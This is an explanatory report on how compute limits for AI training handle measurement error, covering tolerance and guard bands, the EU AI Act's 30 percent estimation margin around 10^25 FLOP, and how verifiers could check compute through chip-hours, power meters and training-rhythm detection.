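# Tolerance bands and permitted slack for measurement error in limits on AI computing

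## Limits, measurement error and the kinds of slack

A compute limit is a cap, set by law or international agreement, on the computing that a company or a state may use for artificial intelligence. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Limits usually apply to training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that training compute is popular with regulators because it roughly tracks how capable a model is and a developer can estimate it before training starts.

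*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four of the eight would forbid training runs above a set amount of computation, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of those four would also cap processing speed, in operations per second, and two of the eight would cap chip production. A limit can also apply to everything a party's data centres do. For this kind of limit, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes compute accounting, in which a verifier (the state or body that checks compliance) estimates how much computing a party has used in total and how much of it the party's declared work explains. In the version described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), the operator has to show that the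 unchecked chip time would not be enough for a forbidden training run.

Whichever quantity the drafters pick, they need a rule for measurements close to the limit. Without any slack, honest parties will face accusations over breaches they did not commit, but too much slack lets a party exceed the limit on purpose and blame the instruments.

### Why the number is an estimate

Erben and colleagues describe two ways to work out training compute. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run, and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The model-based method multiplies the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of training tokens (the pieces of text the model learns from), and then by six, because each token takes about two operations per parameter on the way forward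 through the network and four on the way back.

Utilisation in language model training usually lies between 20 and 60 percent. A 90-day run on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, uses about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 20 percent utilisation and about 4.7 × 10²⁵ at 60 percent. An outsider who knows the exact chips and dates, but not how well the software uses the chips, is therefore left with a threefold range. People with the details can make much closer estimates. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6 percent. Where analysts have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues add that neither method yields the true count, since driver settings, compilers and the chips' instruction sets all affect it, and they suggest that regulators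 allow a margin of error.

Two different actors can be wrong about how much compute a training run uses. One is the party itself, which can misjudge what it is about to do. Erben and colleagues say that three to twelve months before a run, a developer has only an approximate parameter count and "very high uncertainty" about the total, but that in the last days before the start, with the hardware committed, it can forecast the total with high confidence. (They treat the figure at completion as certain, which seems inconsistent with their warning that every figure is an approximation. Presumably they mean that nothing is left to forecast.) A party that makes this kind of error may actually exceed the limit without intending to.

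The verifier's error is a separate error in measuring what the party did, and it can make a party appear to have exceeded the limit when it did not. A developer has some control over its own error because it can stop a training run when its running count nears the limit, whereas a weapons designer cannot stop an explosion partway. An honest party has much less control over the verifier's error.

Either error can be random or systematic. Random error varies from one reading to the next and shrinks when the verifier averages the readings. The average of twelve independent readings has an error about three and a half times smaller than that of a single reading. Systematic error, or bias, is the same in every reading, so averaging does not reduce it. A bathroom scale that flickers by 200 grams has a random error, and one that reads two kilos heavy because of a worn spring has a systematic error.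 Both kinds affect power metering at a data centre. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that meter noise averages out over a long period of monitoring, but the verifier's uncertainty about how much energy each operation uses does not.

### Five forms of slack

People who check products against specifications have long worked on this problem, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. A standard reference is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) issues with other measurement bodies.

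A *tolerance band* is the range above a limit within which a measured value does not count as a breach. The guide's example is a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 percent. Where the limit is 100 km/h, the police write a ticket only at a reading of 107 km/h or more, because at 107 the probability that the driver really broke the limit reaches 99.9 percent. The tolerance band is 7 km/h wide, and 107 km/h is the *alarm level*, the measured value at which the verifier acts.

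A *guard band* is the distance a party keeps below a limit to avoid crossing it by accident. For example, a manufacturer whose resistors may not exceed 1,500.2 ohms ships only those that read 1,500.18 or less. Metrologists use "guard band" for a gap on either side of the limit, so the radar's 7 km/h would also qualify. Tying the term to the party's own margin alone is less confusing.

Under a *counting rule*, the parties assign each object an agreed number instead of measuring it. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, each deployed heavy bomber equipped for nuclear weapons counts as one warhead, according to the US State Department's summary of the *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty*. The rule removes arguments about measurement, but the number may be far from what the bomber can carry. Drafters of a compute limit could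 similarly fix one utilisation figure for everybody.

A *de minimis allowance* is an amount so small that it is not counted or reported under the agreement. Under one proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, monitoring starts at 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used to train AI.

A *breach allowance* is an agreed number of small, unintended breaches that do not count as violations. The United States and the Soviet Union had one for the treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, described it in a 1976 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*: one or two slight breaches a year would not be violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. The allowance existed because a bomb's yield is hard to predict, so it covered errors by the party conducting the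 test, whereas a tolerance band covers the verifier's measurement error. In a dispute, a party that invokes a breach allowance therefore admits that it crossed the limit, which a party invoking a tolerance band does not.

### A limit of 100 and an error of 10

Suppose that the limit is 100 units, that all measurement error is random, and that the verifier's readings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the true value, with a standard deviation of 10 units. About two thirds of readings then fall within 10 units of the true value.

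The verifier can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a finding of a breach against a party that complied. A *missed breach* is a real breach that the verifier does not flag. (The OIML guide attaches "false positive" to the wrongly accepted item, the reverse of how people talk about alarms.) If the alarm level is A and the party's true level is x, the chance that one reading sets off the alarm is

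1 − Φ((A − x) / 10),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre. Five percent of the curve lies more than about 1.64 standard deviations above the centre. An alarm level of 116.5 therefore gives a party that sits exactly at the limit a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each reading. The tolerance band is 16.5 units.

| True level | Chance that one reading sets off the alarm | Chance of at least one alarm in twelve readings |
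|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 100 (the limit) | 5% | 46% |
| 110 | 26% | 97% |
| 120 | 64% | over 99% |
| 133 | 95% | over 99% |

The 5 percent chance of a false alarm applies to each reading, so the risk grows with repeated measurement. With monthly readings, a party at the limit has a 54 percent chance of getting through a year without an accusation (0.95 multiplied by itself twelve times). The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 46 percent over one year and 71 percent over two. A party that runs steadily at 110, a tenth over the limit, sets off the alarm in only about 26 percent of readings. It would have to run at 133 for a single reading to have a 95 percent chance of setting off the alarm.

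Changing the alarm level reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To cut the false alarm rate to 5 percent for the whole year, the verifier would have to raise the alarm level to about 126, and each reading would then have only a 5 percent chance of flagging the party at 110. A more precise instrument lets the verifier reduce both errors. If the standard deviation fell to 5, an alarm level of about 108 would keep false alarms at 5 percent per reading and flag the party at 110 nearly two times in three.

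The last column of the table shows that a year of readings will almost certainly produce at least one alarm against the party at 110, but it will also produce one against nearly half of the parties at the limit, so a single alarm is weak evidence of a violation. Nuclear inspectors have developed tests that accumulate readings for this reason. The figures in the column hold only if the error is random. If the error were entirely systematic, all twelve readings would repeat it, and the chance of an alarm would stay at 5 percent for the party at the limit and 26 percent for the party at 110, however often the verifier measured. The OIML guide assumes that someone has already corrected for every significant systematic effect they recognise. That assumption is reasonable for resistors but much harder to accept for a rival's data centre.

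Even with a 5 percent false alarm rate, far more than 5 percent of the accused can be innocent. Of every 100 resistors the factory makes, 90 meet the specification and 10 do not. Inspection rejects 9 of the 10 bad ones and 7 of the good ones, so 7 of the 16 rejects met the specification. Similarly, suppose a compute agreement has ten parties, nine exactly at the limit and one at 110, and the alarm level is again 116.5 with a standard deviation of 10. In an average month, more than six alarms in ten would fall on a party that had complied. That share would be lower if most parties stayed well below the limit, because false alarms are rare for a party at 90.

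### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

The OIML guide sets out three rules for readings near a limit. Under shared risk, the verifier takes the reading at face value. Both sides bear the consequences of mistakes, and the chance of a wrong decision is as high as 50 percent for a reading right at the limit. Under guarded acceptance, the verifier accepts only readings safely inside the limit, so measurement uncertainty counts against the party. An industrial standard, ISO 14253-1, makes this its default, with a margin of two standard deviations. In the worked example, a party would have to show a reading of 80 or less. Under guarded rejection, the alarm level lies above the limit, so uncertainty counts in the party's favour. According to the guide, inspectors often use this rule when they want clear evidence of a breach before they act, as with speeding tickets.

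The guide describes the choice of rule as a business or policy decision, which mathematics cannot settle. The uncertainty remains even if the drafters refuse to grant a tolerance band. With an alarm level of exactly 100, a party at the limit would face an accusation after half of its readings on average. To bring that risk back down to 5 percent, it would have to aim for 83.5 and give up a sixth of what the agreement allows. This guard band would be 16.5 units wide, the same as the tolerance band it replaces.

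Arms control differs from factory inspection in that a government or an AI company, unlike a resistor, may well know the alarm level and adjust its plans accordingly, though only evidence can show how far parties do so. The party at 110 might be an honest developer that miscounted. It might also have chosen 110 because an inspector would usually miss the overrun, and a faulty meter would be a believable excuse if one caught it. A deliberate overrun kept small enough each time to pass as measurement error is a *creeping violation*, and a single reading is not enough to distinguish it from an accident. Negotiators who wrote limits on nuclear tests, missiles, plutonium and greenhouse gases all had to decide who would get the benefit of the doubt, and then had to accept the consequences of how that party used it.

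## The European Union's 30 percent margin for training compute

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, attaches legal duties to the amount of compute used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a developer to estimate this amount by any method, as long as the estimate is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

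### What happens at 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act sets no limit on training compute, but it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act classes such a model as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork for smaller models, but not for models in this class.

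The two-week notification period starts when the model crosses the threshold or when the developer learns that it will. Large runs need planning and chips reserved in advance, so the Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer notifies the Commission at that point. If it is under, the developer has to keep tracking actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's life, because later fine-tuning adds to the total.

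A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the computing it used. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will weigh, among other factors, how far the total exceeds the threshold, which presumably helps a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ more than one at 10²⁶. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Both procedures make an error near 10²⁵ less serious than it would be under a hard cap.

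### Two ways to reach the number

The guidelines write the hardware-based estimate of training compute, C, as

C = N × L × H × U,

for N chips that run for L seconds at a peak speed of H and a utilisation of U. One of the Commission's worked examples is an unnamed image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. Chip-hours already combine N and L, and they come to 7.2 × 10⁸ chip-seconds. With a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and a utilisation of 50 percent, the result is 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10²³.

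That is another of the Commission's thresholds. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can produce language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose, and its developer must provide documentation and have a copyright policy. The utilisation figure in the example is an assumption. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, a draft from April 2025, lists the same model with a utilisation of 56 percent and a total of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. At 46 percent, the same chips running for the same number of hours would give a total just below 10²³.

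The model-based estimate, for language models, becomes

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

for P parameters and D training tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. This method needs no utilisation figure. It works only for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. For other designs the developer multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass.

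The formula also leaves out some computing that grows with the length of the texts. The guidelines therefore restrict the formula to "large" models, those with far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens the model takes in at once. As written, this test excludes almost nothing, because the threshold for a model that reads 131,000 tokens at a time is only about 11,000 parameters. The drafters presumably meant the width of the network's layers rather than the number of parameters. The omitted computing is usually small. It accounts for the 6 percent gap between the simple and detailed figures for Llama 3.1 405B, where about 5 percent of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens.

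In its draft, the AI Office applies both methods to one small language model. The parameter formula gives 1.98 × 10²² FLOP and the hardware formula 2.1 × 10²², again about 6 percent apart. Erben and colleagues found a larger average gap when they compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs were much further apart.

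They propose making developers report both figures and using the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together) to decide. If the two figures are a factor of 1.4 apart, the mean is within a factor of about 1.18 of each. An annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean instead. For figures this far apart, the two means differ by only about 1 percent, but a regulator would have to pick one. The Commission did not adopt the requirement to report both figures, and developers may use whichever method they prefer.

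The Commission did adopt an allowed margin, which the study had also called for. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, lists the margin among the changes. The draft had only presumed valid any approximation that altered the result by less than 5 percent. That rule covers shortcuts in the arithmetic and barely addresses the accuracy of the total. The Commission explains the 30 percent margin by the difficulty of making precise estimates, for example before training is complete, but does not show how it arrived at the number.

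Given the study's findings, 30 percent looks reasonable for a developer working from its own records. If two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 and the developer reports the higher figure when the lower one is right, its error is 29 percent of the reported figure, which is within the margin. If it reports the lower figure when the higher one is right, the error is 40 percent, which is outside the margin. When analysts have to guess some inputs, the methods can differ by a factor of two, which exceeds the margin whichever figure is reported.

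### What the margin does at the threshold

The 30 percent is a share of the reported figure, so a report of R is acceptable if the true value is between 0.7 × R and 1.3 × R. For a true value of C, acceptable reports therefore range from C / 1.3 to C / 0.7, or from about 23 percent below the true value to about 43 percent above it. If a model's true training compute is exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, the report can be anywhere from about 7.7 × 10²⁴ to about 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

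| Reported estimate (FLOP) | True values within the margin (FLOP) | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 × 10²⁴ to 9.1 × 10²⁴ | Keeps monitoring |
| 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Keeps monitoring |
| 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.24 × 10²⁵ | Keeps monitoring |
| 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.43 × 10²⁵ | Notifies |
| 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 9.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.82 × 10²⁵ | Notifies |
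| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ to 1.95 × 10²⁵ | Notifies |

The Commission's 30 percent margin is a standard of accuracy for estimates of training compute, not a tolerance band around the threshold. A developer that estimates 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP has to notify, and cannot subtract 30 percent to get below the threshold. The estimate is compared with 10²⁵ without adjustment, a rule that metrologists call shared risk. The standard still gives some room above the threshold, because a model that used almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP can have an acceptable estimate below 10²⁵.

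The guidelines settle the routine. The developer estimates before training, records its method, assumptions and uncertainties, and gives the total in any notification to two significant figures. (That is finer than the margin can support. The difference between 1.1 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ is about 9 percent.)

The guidelines do not settle what happens when an honest estimate turns out to be wrong. Suppose a developer estimates 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later calculates 1.1 × 10²⁵ from its logs. Under the Act, the model joined the systemic-risk class when it crossed the threshold, and the Commission can fine a developer that failed to notify. The guidelines do not say that an estimate within 30 percent is a defence. The duty to keep monitoring suggests that the developer should notify once it has the better figure, but the two-week notification period may have run out by then if it started when the model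 crossed the threshold.

It is also unclear how likely a crossing must be before the developer has to act. The Commission says that a developer may have to give notice before training ends if it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. Suppose a developer estimates its total at 9.5 × 10²⁴, its errors follow a bell curve, and 30 percent is two standard deviations. The chance that the true total exceeds 10²⁵ is then about 36 percent, which may or may not count as reasonably likely.

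A less scrupulous developer might use the margin to underreport its compute. If it expects to use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it could report 9.5 × 10²⁴, because the expected value is within 30 percent of the reported one. This satisfies the literal wording of the margin, but it should fail under the Act itself. The developer knows that its model will cross the threshold, and that knowledge starts the two-week notification period regardless of the figure it reports.

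Proving it would be harder, because the evidence of what the developer expected is in the developer's files. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the hardware and parameter figures, but their example of an implausible mismatch is a gap of more than tenfold, and a discount of 20 percent would not show up in that comparison. Catching it would take checks that do not rely on the developer's word.

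To be sure of staying below the threshold, an honest developer that can measure compute only to within 30 percent has to plan for an estimate of 7.7 × 10²⁴ or less, which is a guard band of almost a quarter. It can instead notify and accept the extra duties, an option that a party to a ban would not have. Erben and colleagues play down errors of this size, arguing that compute thresholds distinguish between models that differ tenfold. This is fair for most models but does little to help a developer planning a run close to 10²⁵.

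### What counts as training compute

Under the Commission's general rule for the 10²⁵ threshold, developers count all computing that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of what to include and what to exclude.

| Activity | Counts toward 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic (machine-made) training data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
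| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments, and research that only teaches the staff something | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from an older one | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Recomputing activations (intermediate results) to save memory | No |

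Choices like these can change a total by more than measurement error does. A dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens uses 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the simple formula, which is under the threshold if the figure is accurate. But one trillion of those tokens might be synthetic, selected as the best tenth of ten trillion generated by a model of the same size. The discarded tokens count too, because the developer had to generate them all to make the selection. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter, so generating all ten trillion adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the developer must notify.

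If the developer published the synthetic data, the total would fall back to 9.0 × 10²⁴. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data, a practical reason unrelated to the model's capabilities. The same model can therefore be above or below the threshold, with totals 22 percent apart, depending on whether a data set is online. Each synthetic token that the developer keeps takes 20 operations per parameter to produce and only six to train on, so a larger share of synthetic data would widen the gap quickly.

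Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate any synthetic data that another developer could reuse. They concede that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, but they worry about treating companies that make such data in-house differently from those that buy it.

The disagreement over combined models is larger. The study considers a developer that joins ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one. By default, it counts only the total for the largest component, 10²⁵, even though a developer could exploit that rule to hide computing. The Commission wants the training of all the combined weights included, which gives 10²⁶. Both definitions are defensible, but they differ by a factor of ten, and measurement cannot settle which is right.

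Distillation has the opposite effect. A parent model might take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and pass much of its ability to a smaller model that takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model's total includes only its own 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the forward passes the parent ran to generate any unpublished training data.

Recomputed activations matter mostly when compute is measured at the chip. Activations are intermediate results from the forward pass that the backward pass needs, and developers often discard some and recalculate them to save memory. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of the six in the formula. A perfect hardware counter would therefore read a third higher than the legally correct total.

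Number formats can cause a similar mix-up. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, but chips typically run about twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. Using the peak speed for the wrong format in the hardware formula therefore puts the estimate off by a factor of about two, even if the utilisation figure is exact.

### The one-third rule for modified models

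Many companies take an existing model and train it further, and the Commission did not want each of them to take on the duties of a developer. Under its guideline, a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the further training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. This works as a de minimis allowance, since a smaller addition normally creates no duties for the company.

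The draft set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for models in the systemic-risk class. The Commission changed it to a fraction of the original model's training compute because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a bigger model. The allowance therefore grows with the original. If the original was trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another company may add up to 2 × 10²⁵, twice the amount that puts a new model in the systemic-risk class. A company that doesn't know the original's total and can't estimate it must use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as its threshold, so for very large models, knowing the total gives it a larger allowance.

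Measurement error matters more for a ratio, because both amounts are estimates. If each is off by up to 30 percent in opposite directions, an addition that appears to be a third of the original could be from 18 to 62 percent of it.

The allowance also leaves a gap below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another, acting independently, adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold, but the addition is only 22 percent of the original, so the second company does not normally become a provider. If the first company had done the extra training itself, or hired someone to do it, the whole amount would have counted and it would have had to notify the Commission. Under the AI Office's draft, a company whose addition took the total above 10²⁵ would have had the systemic-risk duties if it knew, or should have known, how much compute the original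 model used. The final text has no such condition, and no rule for several companies that each add a little less than a third. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission can still designate the model, but it would first have to learn of the case.

Erben and colleagues proposed a different de minimis allowance, under which developers could skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20 percent of the total. They chose 20 percent by rounding up the error that remains after averaging the two methods, reasoning that anything smaller could not be distinguished from that error. But omissions always lower the total, so they act as a systematic error and do not cancel out. A developer that left out a full 20 percent and then used the whole 30 percent margin could report a model at 10²⁵ FLOP as 6.2 × 10²⁴. The Commission did not adopt this proposal.

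### Enforcement and the review of the threshold

The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Amendments to the Act, which Mayer Brown (2026) says are meant to simplify implementation and reduce overlap with other rules, took effect on 27 July. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which carries the official versions of the guidelines, gives their publication date as 18 July 2025 and lists no amended text. The Commission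 has promised to review the guidelines in light of enforcement and court rulings, and that review is the most likely source of answers about the 30 percent margin.

The threshold itself may change. Bertuzzi reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10²⁶ so that regulators can concentrate on a number of models they are able to evaluate. With a higher threshold, the 30 percent margin would allow a larger absolute error. At 10²⁶, a developer whose model had just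 crossed the threshold could in good faith report as little as 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a shortfall of 2.3 × 10²⁵, which is more than twice today's threshold.

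## How accurately an outsider can measure computing

The European Commission starts from a figure that the developer supplies. Under an agreement between rivals, the verifier could not rely on that figure and would have to check it from outside, with meters, inspections and chip records. Three studies from the autumn of 2026 quantify how well some of these checks work.

### Compute accounting

In compute accounting, the verifier estimates all the computing at a party's known data centres and subtracts the declared work that it has confirmed, for example by re-running parts of it on a computer that both sides trust. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the verifier doesn't need to know what that computing was used for. A larger remainder doesn't prove a breach, but it means the verifier can't rule one out.

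No simple measurement gives a chip's rate of computation. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, utilisation ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. A verifier could compare the hours that chips were active with the hours the declared work should have needed. It could also estimate the number of operations from the power the chips drew, or check whether the pattern of power use fits the declared work.

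Counting chip-hours depends on a guess about efficiency, although it sounds like the easiest method. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 90 days, which leaves 21.6 million chip-hours to account for. The operator honestly declares 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which kept every chip busy throughout at 40 percent utilisation. To be safe, the verifier assumes that a competent operator would reach 50 percent. On that assumption, the work needed only 17.3 million chip-hours, and the other 4.3 million, enough for 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, look unexplained.

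If the verifier instead assumes 40 percent and the operator reaches 50, the same declared work leaves 4.3 million chip-hours free, and the accounts still balance. Either way the error is systematic, so it grows as the record gets longer. After a year, the honest operator would have more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations to explain, while a limit on a single training run would not have changed.

To protect honest parties, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests assuming a utilisation that operators achieve in practice, rather than a large overestimate, and giving technical help to operators who fall short of it. Better estimates of the declared work would also help. The estimator in *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, calibrated on language model training in 88 configurations, had a median error of 10.4 percent on workloads it had not seen, well inside the EU's 30 percent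 margin. Like the other methods in this section, it is less accurate when a party tries to conceal what it is doing. Its median error then rose to about 25 percent, and its worst estimate was 41 percent too low.

### Executed operations and declared operations

Even a perfect count of operations would not show how much computing counts toward a limit, mainly because of recomputation. The EU's guidelines leave recomputed activations out of the total, but recomputing them still uses chip time and electricity.

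The size of the gap depends on how much the developer chooses to recompute. NVIDIA's *Activation Recompute*, a page in the documentation for its training software, distinguishes between repeating whole layers of the network, which saves the most memory and takes the most computing, and repeating only selected parts of each layer. Repeating the entire forward pass adds a third to the count. Repeating only the attention step, in which the model relates the tokens of a text to one another, adds much less, about 1 percent for a model with 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide, that reads 2,048 tokens at a time.

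With full recomputation, the chips therefore execute 1.33 × 10²⁵ operations in a run honestly described as 10²⁵ FLOP. Safety tests and failed experiments, which the EU's guidelines also leave out, run on the same chips. If they add an eighth to that total, the chips execute 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the developer's figure of 10²⁵ is still correct.

A verifier that expects the two figures to match would find 5 × 10²⁴ operations unexplained. Allowing 1.5 executed operations for every declared one would protect this developer, but another developer that declares the same amount and recomputes nothing could then perform 5 × 10²⁴ operations of undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes writing a maximum ratio into the rules and requiring developers to stay below it. A ratio of one would in effect forbid recomputation and make training substantially less efficient. The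 problem is smaller for inference, the running of a finished model, where executed and declared counts match by default.

### What a power meter leaves open

A power meter is attractive because the verifier can own it and install it outside the chips. Every operation uses energy, so total energy use should set an upper bound on total computing. Kimpson and colleagues tested how tight that bound is on Nvidia's A100.

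One set of tests ran matrix multiplications, the basic arithmetic of AI, in 60 combinations of number format, memory use and data. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, but even within one 16-bit format, the energy varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the values being multiplied. Idle power also varied, from 63 to 96 watts, because a chip that has just finished a heavy job draws more than a cold one.

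A given energy reading is therefore compatible with very different amounts of computing. The study expresses the ambiguity as β, the largest amount of undeclared computing that the reading cannot exclude, divided by the machine's declared capacity. Declared capacity means the number of operations that the machine could do over the period at peak speed in the declared number format. β is the smaller of two quantities:

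h × (r₂ − r₁) / r₀ + b  and  (1 − h) × γ.

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₂ are the lowest and highest energy use per declared operation, and r₀ is the lowest energy use per undeclared operation. The term b covers the uncertainty about idle power. The factor γ is the peak speed for undeclared work divided by the peak speed in the declared format, and it equals 2 if the undeclared work uses 8-bit numbers. The left expression is the amount of computing that the unexplained energy could power, and the right expression is the amount that would fit into the remaining machine time.

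With the measured values (r₁ = 1.10, r₂ = 2.19, r₀ = 0.51 and b = 0.26), the worst case occurs when declared work uses 42 percent of capacity. Both expressions then equal about 1.16, so the meter cannot rule out undeclared work of about 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because of the faster number format.

This is an upper bound because it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its least favourable value at once. In a direct test, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that used the same energy, although one job in each pair did extra work equal to as much as 0.41 of capacity. The worst-case ambiguity for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Both figures assume that the verifier has confirmed the declared work and its number format.

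More information brings the ceiling down. In the table, each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier can establish or assume | Ceiling on the ambiguity, as a multiple of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran, in the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy that the declared work needs, from re-running it under known conditions | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
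| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

An ambiguity of 0.059 would be good enough for many purposes, but the conditions for achieving it are demanding. Re-running the work helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and nobody has a deployable way to observe that from outside. Without the clock speed, the ceiling stays at about one. The 0.34 figure also depends on the verifier's hardware matching the party's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. That is plausible for chips of the same model, but a gap of 0.2, the value assumed for chips from different vendors, would leave an ambiguity of 0.54. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the undeclared work would be and what state the chip was in.

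Over 90 days, 10,000 A100s have a capacity of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If the same fractions held at that scale, the ambiguity would be 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations in the first row of the table and 1.4 × 10²⁴ in the last. Even the smaller figure exceeds the strictest proposed limit on training, 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimpson and colleagues do not offer a formula for a whole facility, where the operator can spread work over chips in many ways. They also took their readings from the chip's own energy counter. An external meter would add further errors, including errors from power lost in conversion and cooling.

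These figures already assume a perfect meter, so a better one would not reduce them. The meter also measures executed operations, so the gap between executed and declared operations is additional to these figures.

### Recognising training from a facility's power

A verifier can try to determine what kind of computing took place rather than how much. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging results, which draws less. The cycle repeats about once a second. Inference for many users doesn't follow a regular cycle like this.

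Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that looks for this rhythm in readings from the facility's power meter. It divides a five-minute record into 36 overlapping pieces and measures how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second stands out in each piece. It then searches for a series of strong frequencies, one per piece, with no large jumps between consecutive pieces. This lets it follow a training run whose rhythm speeds up or slows down, as real runs do when a chip overheats or a network link gets congested.

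The researchers tested the detector on 400 simulated power records, 200 with a large training run and 200 with inference in its place. They set the alarm level so that 1 percent of the records without the large run would trigger a false alarm. The detector found all the openly run training when the rhythm drifted moderately and 96 percent at the strongest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98 percent of runs with a constant rhythm but only 23 percent when the rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

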